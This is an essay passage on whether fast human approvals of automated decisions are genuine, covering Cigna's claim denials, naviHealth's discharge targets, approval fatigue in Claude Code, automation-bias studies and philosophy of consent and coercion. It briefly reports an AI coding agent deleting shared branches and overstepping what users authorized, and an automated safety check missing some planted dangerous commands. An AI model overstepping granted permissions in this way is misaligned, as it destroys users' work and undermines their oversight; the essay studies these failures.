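Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that average. But one doctor denied about 60,000 requests in a single month, so even if she did nothing else for twenty-one eight-hour days, she had at most about ten seconds for each. This calculation relies on a company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about its numbers.

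Ten seconds is enough to compare two codes but not to read a medical record. One of the 60,000 denials was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Then an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

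In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a simple process for paying doctors faster. On its page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna adds that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94 percent of the claims go through automatically, and that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no artificial intelligence, and in its May 2025 answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case is therefore about simple automation, but the doctors were in much the same position as someone approving an AI's decisions, since software had picked out the claims to deny and a doctor had to sign the denials.

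The lawsuit began in California in July 2023. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He set no minimum review time because the question was who had made the decision.

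At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' account of how Cigna's doctors worked, so he did not decide whether it was true. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not shown which plan terms entitled them to payment. He also found no genuine dispute that three of the six patients had never had a claim go through PxDx, and he dismissed those three patients' other claims.

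Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses. The parties proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent a larger class, and the court has set the trial for November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. Neither court seems to have decided yet how long the doctors spent or whether it was long enough.

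Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves, and that Cigna had once paid such claims. Cigna could have kept paying them, or it could have told patients that a code-matching rule decided. Telling patients this would have meant changing plans that promised a doctor's decision, and many states also require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. If the former employees are right, the signatures let Cigna apply an automatic rule while appearing to meet those requirements.

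### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who work with AI agents also receive many approval requests, though on a smaller scale. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission by default before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

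Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of commands. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for upcoming work.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. They blocked about 17 percent of the commands planted early in a session, but about 5 percent of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

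Anthropic then gave the same 1,053 commands to the automated check behind auto mode, a system that uses an AI model to decide whether an action should go ahead. The check blocked 937 of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the check had let through, so adding their review to the check would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real harm. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Unless the vendor assigned the position of the planted prompt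 at random, testers who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

The number of dangerous commands blocked also doesn't measure how often a reviewer blocks harmless ones. A check that refused every command would have blocked all 1,053 dangerous ones. The version tested in Anthropic's earlier article wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff, which partly answers this worry.

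Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found that 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These figures are suggestive, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

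In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomes the change with some reservations. He agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he points out that the automated check still missed 11 percent of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

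Even if the check protects users better than their own clicking does, it can't authorize anything for them. It only assesses what they have already authorized. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the check let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent could still ask her about that one step, and she would be more likely to read the question if it were the only one that afternoon.

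### What to ask about

Users who accept nearly every command turn down many plans. This may be partly because plans are more often wrong, or because users reject a plan just to ask for a small change, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. But a plan is also easier to judge than a command. It describes what the agent is trying to do, which the user knows more about than anyone else. It also usually comes before the work starts, while a command prompt may interrupt her in the middle of something else, perhaps after dozens of other prompts that day.

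This suggests that how much each approval covers matters as much as the total time. If the user with 400 old files had to approve each deletion separately, at five seconds a file, she would need 33 minutes and would probably stop reading long before the end. If the agent instead sorted the files into eight groups, such as installers, duplicate photographs and scanned letters, she could spend 30 seconds on each group and finish in four minutes, and she would be more likely to notice the letters.

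The risk with larger units is that a broad approval may seem to cover actions the user never thought of. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. An approval screen can reduce this risk by asking about the plan first and returning to the user only for steps that are hard to undo or that the plan didn't mention. Auto mode similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

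Many users had already stopped approving every command individually. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. A user who writes such a rule makes one real decision, but it may cover far more than she had in mind.

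### When the approver trusts the machine

Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself, can occur even in a short session. People can read every word on the screen and still give too much weight to the machine's recommendation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. There was no real AI product,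 and a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would be a poor one, so the effect may differ in size in a working clinic.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had such training. Those who saw only correct recommendations from a language model scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, while those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The doctors weren't required to follow the advice, yet the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

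Distrust may not protect people either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted the AI's wrong recommendations less than its right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and relied little on the AI. Specialists doing a familiar task may find it easier to check a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Giving an approver more time may therefore help less than making the decision easier to check, because people tend to skip an hour-long check even when they have time for it.

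One common remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. The simplest version has them record their own answer first. Research reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives some reason to expect this to work. People deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and so did doctors, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation.

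But people who form a view first may still abandon it. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, all the participants decided alone before they read the AI's reasoning, and reading it still led them to make less use of what only they knew. The experiment didn't include people who saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from it whether deciding alone helped.

For value choices, recording a view first also keeps the hospital's director from mistaking the system's figure for a medical fact. If she has already written down how much waiting time should count when she sees the figure, she will at least notice any disagreement and have to think about it. This takes time, but she needs to do it only once for each rule.

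### When a fast approval is genuine

A fast approval can still be meaningful if the approver did the slow thinking earlier. A programmer who has run the same test command a thousand times doesn't need to study it again. A director who has spent three months arguing about the bed rule can approve tonight's list in a few seconds if she only has to check whether it follows the rule. The capacity formula leaves out this earlier thinking because it counts only what the approver does at the time of approval.

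Earlier thinking can cover many cases. If a committee spends 100 hours on a coverage policy that later settles 300,000 claims, it has spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. An average of 1.2 seconds therefore doesn't by itself prove that nobody thought about the decisions. Cigna made a similar argument in court, saying that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on the medical literature.

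This is a serious argument, and ProPublica's own reporting offers some support for it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and acknowledged that patients would have a "negative customer experience". Somebody at Cigna therefore weighed the effects on patients and the savings before adding the test.

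But the doctors who later signed the denials had not necessarily weighed them, and earlier thinking about a policy can't replace looking at the case in hand. Someone still has to check whether the policy covers the case and whether the case has some feature that the policy's writers didn't foresee. Van Terheyden's claim had such a feature. His test was meant to find out whether he had a condition, so a list of approved diagnoses was a poor guide to whether he needed it. If the doctor who signed his denial confirmed only that two codes didn't match, she certified what the software had already established and did not judge whether he needed the test. The plans in the California case promised that a doctor would make that judgment. Cigna says that its doctors could disagree with a proposed denial, so evidence that they sometimes did would help its case.

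Experts may recognise a pattern at once because they have seen many like it and later learned which of their judgements were wrong. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced trainees had about 90% lower odds of showing automation bias than less advanced ones, though the small sample makes this estimate uncertain. In the mammogram experiment, however, even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. A long career is therefore some reason to trust a quick approval, but not a sufficient one.

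A fast approval is genuine, rather than a reflex, if the approver would have answered differently had the case been different in a way that matters to her. A programmer who approves test commands in half a second but stops at one that would erase a database is still paying attention. Most of Anthropic's testers did not stop. The approver also has to be able to see the difference. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender, and even a skilled doctor can't respond to facts she can't see.

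Some other signs are easier to observe. An approver who is paying attention will usually take longer over unusual cases than routine ones, so if all her approvals take two seconds, there is reason to doubt that she is. She should also be able to say which earlier decision she is relying on and why she made it. An approver applying someone else's policy may be unable to give the reasons for it, but she can still certify that a case falls under it if she looked at the case.

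Expertise does less to justify a quick approval when the decision is a value choice. A radiologist can learn from biopsies which of her quick readings were wrong, but the director gets no such correction. The director could sign a hundred such rules and get faster without getting better at judging them. Her quick signature on tonight's list can be a genuine endorsement because she spent months on the rule. If the developers change the rule, for example by changing the weight on waiting time, she has to think about it again before she signs.

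## Real alternatives and the power to refuse

An approver can understand a decision and have plenty of time to think about it, yet still have no real choice. She may lack an acceptable alternative even when she can refuse, as when a patient will probably die without the only operation that treats her illness. Or she may lack the power to refuse even when she knows of better options, as when a hospital will introduce the worst of four bed rules whatever its director answers.

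### An adequate range of options

Much of the philosophy of options starts from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists Raz's conditions for such a life: the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Raz invented two characters to show what makes a range of options inadequate, and *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025), an essay in Polish on his moral philosophy, describes both. The Man in the Pit is trapped for life. He has what he needs to survive, but his only choices are trivial and short-term, such as whether to scratch the left or the right side of his nose. The Hounded Woman is alone on a desert island with a fierce beast that hunts her. Staying alive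 takes all her strength and intelligence, so she can't pursue any other goal.

An approver can be in either position. If the bed rule's approval screen only lets the director value a day of waiting at 1.9, 2.0 or 2.1 percentage points of survival, she has three options but little more choice than the man in the pit. A claims reviewer who expects to lose her job if she refuses anything is more like the hounded woman, because she judges every claim by what her decision could mean for her job.

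The comparison has limits, because Raz was writing about whole lives. Someone with a rich and varied life can sign a form with only one option and be no less autonomous. Adding options doesn't always help, either. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some options entice people away from plans they care about, and that people need options they see as worth pursuing. A director would probably do better with three bed rules based on different priorities than with fifty that are nearly identical.

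Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good, so bad options add nothing to it. Wall disagrees here too and thinks that some people need access to bad options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also finds Raz's claim too strong. When an AI system's proposal is right, "reject" is a bad option, and on Raz's view the director might lose nothing of value if the hospital removed it. But nobody knows in advance which proposals are right, so she needs the option every time, even if Raz is correct about the cases where the proposal is right.

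### When no alternative is acceptable

Serena Olsaretti's account applies more easily to a single signature. According to a review of her book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a choice non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. Without an objective standard, a man who thinks only champagne is fit to drink could claim that he was forced to drink it at a party.

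Whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person makes it. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) recounts Olsaretti's examples of Daisy and Wendy. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave. Nobody would stop her, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city with a fence that nobody can get through. She stays voluntarily, even though she is not free to leave, because she likes living there and has never wanted to go.

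If voluntariness depends on a person's reasons, it also depends on her beliefs about her options. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace, another manager, has heard Hilda's story, and when she is robbed too, she assumes the gun is empty. She opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. The gun is loaded, but Grace acts voluntarily because the danger was not part of her reason.

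The singing teacher with cancer of the larynx could be in Hilda's position. Suppose her consent screen offers only the higher dose of radiation or no treatment, and leaves out the lower dose, which would be gentler on her voice. She signs because she believes that refusing means dying of cancer. An acceptable alternative exists, but on Olsaretti's account her choice is forced, because she makes it believing there is none.

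Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about what can make an option unacceptable. Colburn gives the example of a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond. Walking on would be morally unacceptable, so if any kind of unacceptability counted, the swimmer would save the baby non-voluntarily and would not be responsible for doing so. Colburn avoids this result by counting only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepts his point about beliefs but thinks an option's moral character can also affect whether a choice is voluntary.

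Their disagreement affects whether the director's approval counts as voluntary. Suppose she signs the bed rule because every other rule she knows of would let more patients die, though nothing bad will happen to her if she refuses. On Colburn's version she signs voluntarily, while on an unrestricted version her choice is forced. Colburn's version seems better. The hospital employs her to find the least bad rule for moral reasons, and it would be odd if doing that job excused her from answering for the rule.

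A more basic objection is that if valid consent required an acceptable alternative, a patient could not consent to the only operation that would save her life. This is less damaging than it looks, because Olsaretti uses voluntariness to decide who should bear the burdens of a choice, not what other people may do. The surgeon may still operate, but if the operation leaves the patient hoarse, it would be unfair to refuse her help on the grounds that she chose it.

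The account also implies that a person can be forced without anyone forcing her, which is de Jasay's complaint in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who takes any wage offered because the alternative is unemployment. The philosopher Brixel is closer to Olsaretti on this point and treats both coercion by other people and duress from bad circumstances as compromising autonomy. Suppose every AI agent on the market requires access to all of a user's files, and she can't do her job without one. No company has threatened her, but she has given her permission because she had no acceptable alternative, and a company that later loses her files has a weak case for saying that she accepted the risk.

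### The man who is glad to stay

Some choices seem voluntary even though the person had only one option. John Locke gives the classic example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke says he stays voluntarily, although he isn't at liberty to leave. Olsaretti can agree, since the man stays because of the company and not because of the lock.

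Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) makes a similar case about responsibility. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black doesn't intervene. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones can be responsible when something has already settled what he will do. If it doesn't, Jones could have decided otherwise.

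Wall describes a person whose position is closer to an approver's. This person believes he has several options, weighs them and picks the best, which by luck is the only one he really had. Wall thinks that when the person finds out, he will judge that his choice lacked something significant, because autonomy depends partly on what he could have done had he decided differently. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the person disagreed with what he picked.

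So a person can endorse a rule without having alternatives. If the director thinks the only workable bed rule is a good one, for reasons she accepts, she endorses it as fully as if she had picked it from twenty. But her signature is evidence that the rule is good only if she would have been less likely to sign a bad one. If she would have signed the only rule on offer either way, a later reader of the log can't learn anything about its quality from her signature.

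A director with only one option also has reason to be suspicious of her own agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. Philosophers disagree about whether people can hold such preferences autonomously. Uma Narayan, for example, counts any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless serious impairment or outright coercion affected it. Even on her view, the director could usefully ask whether she would have liked the rule as much if another had been available.

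A certificate can also be meaningful when there are no alternatives, provided that the person who signs it could have withheld it. A statistician can truthfully certify the only survival model the hospital has. But if her only option on the form is "checked and correct", her signature may be honest, yet nobody can distinguish it from the signature she would have had to give for a broken model.

Whether approval can authorize a decision that would have gone ahead anyway is a harder question. Suppose the file-deleting agent would have wiped the user's folder whatever she answered. If she says yes and means it, she has arguably still waived her claim, because the deletion would have wronged her if she had said no, even though saying no would not have stopped it. But her yes did nothing to protect her. The director's signature, by contrast, has only the power the hospital gives it, and the hospital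 gives it none if the bed rule would have started that evening anyway.

### How the menu gets made

The philosopher David Enoch observes that people usually have a heavily restricted set of options when they consent, and that the force of "I hereby consent" depends strongly on such background conditions. When an AI system drafts the proposal, the system or the company that deploys it usually decides which options the approver has.

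The simplest way to shape someone's choice is to leave out an option. The singing teacher can't ask for a lower dose that she has never heard of. A bed-allocation system might offer rules that weigh survival and waiting time in different proportions but omit the option of drawing lots among patients with similar chances. The director could compare every listed rule carefully and still not realise that the developers had already made the largest choice by excluding a lottery.

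Leaving options out can improve decisions, though. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes a method in which a system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person's choice was limited this way. The method needs a right answer that developers can check against past cases, so it can narrow the possible diagnoses for a rash but can't help decide how much weight to give waiting time.

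Order and wording can influence an approver even if the screen leaves nothing out. Listing bed rules by the number of deaths each would cause puts a rule that favours survival first, while listing them by the longest wait puts a different rule first. DeGrazia and Millum describe an experiment in which clinic patients watched one of two videos about a heart procedure. The first ended with the statement that 99 percent of patients have none of the complications, and the second with the statement that one in a hundred has them. Patients who saw the first video were more likely to say they would agree to the procedure when its only purpose was to relieve chest pain. DeGrazia and Millum consider such framing manipulative if it leads someone to give a risk too much or too little weight. They don't think manipulation alone invalidates consent, because the person still has her options and the facts.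 A designer who frames a screen to get more approvals can therefore wrong the user and still get her valid consent.

A default determines what happens if the approver does nothing. DeGrazia and Millum accept that silence can amount to consent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. An approval system that treats 24 hours of silence as a yes relies on the same principle, but the people in the meeting heard the question, and an approver may not have seen the request. If the director missed it because she was on a plane, the log will still record her approval.

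A pseudo-option is a choice that an approver appears to have but that can't make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. The distinction is useful because a company may defend a useless button by pointing out that hardly anyone presses it. Low use of a working button may mean only that people seldom need it, but the number of presses is irrelevant if the button doesn't work.

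### The drone experiment

An approver may not be able to tell a pseudo-option from a real one by how responsible she feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recruited 280 people online to monitor a simulated delivery drone, and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

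The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system, which participants believed was real, greyed out supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated, from one to seven, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and did the same for the system and its developer.

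People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ either, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

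Restricting people to a single action also made them faster and more accurate, but cutting the number from six to four or two made no detectable difference to either. People in every group seldom rejected all the actions. The total is 50 in the results section but 44 out of 2,800 decisions in the discussion. By the first count, the group with one action rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions, twice as often as any other group rejected everything. Having only one option therefore didn't make people entirely passive, though they rejected it only about 3 percent of the time.

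Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to leave only pseudo-choices. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, says that pseudo-choices may be enough to make people feel autonomous.

The design of the tenth flight makes this warning stronger than the papers suggest. No available action could have saved the drone, so by Sterz and colleagues' definition, all six actions were pseudo-options. Participants with six actions had no more power over the crash than those with one, but they still felt more responsible for it.

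Feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The participants with more actions had been able to prevent crashes on the earlier flights, and may reasonably have assumed they could have prevented this one. They were novices with nothing at stake, and each rated their own responsibility with a single question. But if the result holds in real workplaces, a company could lead its approvers to sincerely accept blame by giving them two useless buttons.

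### What makes a refusal real

To refuse effectively, an overseer must be able to stop or change something. Sterz and colleagues call this ability causal power, and how much of it an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot needs a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the system's ranking and report a fault. Laws on high-risk AI increasingly require that a person be able to override the system, but an override button can formally meet this requirement and still have little effect. A refusal may only delay a decision if the same proposal then goes to a colleague who approves everything, or if the system resubmits it the next morning with one word changed.

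A reviewer also needs enough time to refuse. A hypothetical claims reviewer has 60 cases to finish in an eight-hour day. Reading a case and approving the system's decision takes her four minutes, or four hours for all 60. Each refusal requires a report that takes another 40 minutes, so she can write only six in the remaining four hours. If the system is wrong in 15 percent of her cases, she should refuse nine, so she must approve three bad decisions, miss her target or work late. This can happen without anyone forbidding her to refuse, and without any manager knowing that the system's errors are getting through.

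Refusing is hard partly because an approver can blame the system for a mistake she approved, but not for one she made by overriding it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding an output may decide against it if they think they couldn't explain it well. Reports can be useful records, so a company might ask for a short one after refusals and after a sample of approvals. If approving and refusing take about the same effort, the number of refusals is better evidence of what approvers think.

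An approver also needs standing to refuse, which means that the other people involved accept her right to object. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says that in his opinion an approver needs the authority to call something wrong, and that nobody will push the red button if they are penalised for it. For example, a junior nurse may have the same "reject" button as a consultant physician, but if the ward expects her to ring him before using it, he effectively holds the power to refuse.

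A person's standing to refuse an AI decision can also conflict with another part of their job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system's shortlist. If the only remedy is to interview people who look less qualified, overseeing the system properly will make her appear bad at hiring.

### When an employer's pressure voids an approval

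All employees work under some pressure, and most of it leaves their decisions their own. Philosophers usually distinguish acceptable pressure from coercion by asking whether someone has made a threat or an offer. A threat is a proposal to make a person worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge whether she would be worse or better off.

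Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and the two can differ. In one of his examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave does what the owner wants. This is an offer compared with what the slave could predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick thinks the moral baseline applies here because the slave himself would prefer it.

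DeGrazia and Millum also favour a moral baseline. They imagine a public pharmacist who won't hand over medicine without a bribe. He coerces patients because they should get the medicine without paying him, even if a bribe is the only way they ever get it and his demand leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise be. A surgeon doesn't coerce a patient by honestly telling him that he will die without an operation, since she didn't create the danger and proposes to make him better off.

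In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal coerces someone if it is wrong to make it and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. This explains why a wrongful threat can be too weak to invalidate consent. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of a doctor who threatens to reveal some trivial fact about a patient to the patient's child. The doctor behaves badly, but the patient can easily ignore the threat, so her consent may still be valid.

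Suppose a manager tells a claims reviewer to approve a batch of denials unread or lose her job. It is wrong to make her job depend on signing false statements, and if she can't find other work, she has no reasonable alternative. On Wertheimer's account, she is then coerced. The manager would do nothing wrong by threatening to fire a reviewer who refuses every claim so that she can go home early, because nobody is entitled to keep a job while refusing to do it. A manager who only sighs when a reviewer overrides the system puts some pressure on her, but far too little to invalidate her signature.

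Offering a reviewer a bonus for every approval doesn't coerce her, but it may damage the approval as much as a threat would. Her certificate is worth having only if she would withhold it when the check failed, and the bonus gives her a reason to sign anyway. A threat does the same. If she did read the file and the denial was correct, the threat doesn't make her certificate false, but anyone who knows about the threat has less reason to rely on the certificate.

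When an approval is meant as an endorsement, a threat gives the reviewer a reason to sign whether or not she thinks the decision is right. A frightened reviewer may sincerely agree with a denial, but her signature no longer shows that she does. When the approval is meant to authorize something, coercion has a more definite effect, because a person who forces someone to agree gains no permission by doing so. A company that forces its director to sign can't then defend the bed rule to patients by saying that the director agreed to it.

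### The naviHealth targets

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news outlet STAT described this kind of pressure at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth managed the care of older Americans after they left hospital. An algorithm called nH Predict forecast how many days each patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the forecast, and later narrowed the target to 1 percent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

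For a stay forecast at 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly disagree with the algorithm by even one day. If it applied to the average, an employee could give one patient two extra days only by shortening other patients' stays. An employee who thought a forecast was too short could say so, but either she or another patient would have to bear the consequences.

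UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and that its coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota that month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. As in the Cigna litigation, the contract claim relied on plan documents that described clinical staff and doctors as making the decisions. The judge didn't decide how much the algorithm had influenced the coverage decisions.

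The targets are old, and the evidence for them is a news investigation that no court had tested when the judge ruled. If the reports are accurate, the staff had an alternative, since they could recommend a longer stay, but they couldn't refuse the forecast without serious consequences for themselves. By Wertheimer's tests, the pressure was coercive if keeping a job depended on cutting care that a patient was entitled to, and if the employee couldn't easily find another job. A target that only prompted staff to explain unusual cases would have been ordinary management.

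### The moral crumple zone

An approver who can't really refuse may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if she had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

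One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Official accounts attributed much of the accident to the operators' errors, which were real, but designers had given them a misleading panel.

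Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has the power to affect it, enough knowledge of her situation, and control over her own actions. An approver whose refusal changes nothing lacks that power, so on their account she is not responsible for the outcome. Her case differs from that of Frankfurt's Jones, who was responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Jones did the thing himself, whereas a director whose signature is disconnected from the bed rule brings nothing about. She may deserve criticism for welcoming a cruel rule or for certifying a model she never checked, but that is criticism of her signing, because someone else put the rule into effect.

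The crumple zone is probably harder to see when the approver had a little power. A naviHealth employee who recommended a discharge she thought was too early contributed to it, and fear for her job might excuse her only in part. Her share of the blame should depend on what she stood to lose by refusing and whether she tried to. The managers who set the target could have changed it without risking a patient's care or their own jobs over a single case, so they should answer for most of its consequences.

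## Hypothetical consent as a substitute for approval

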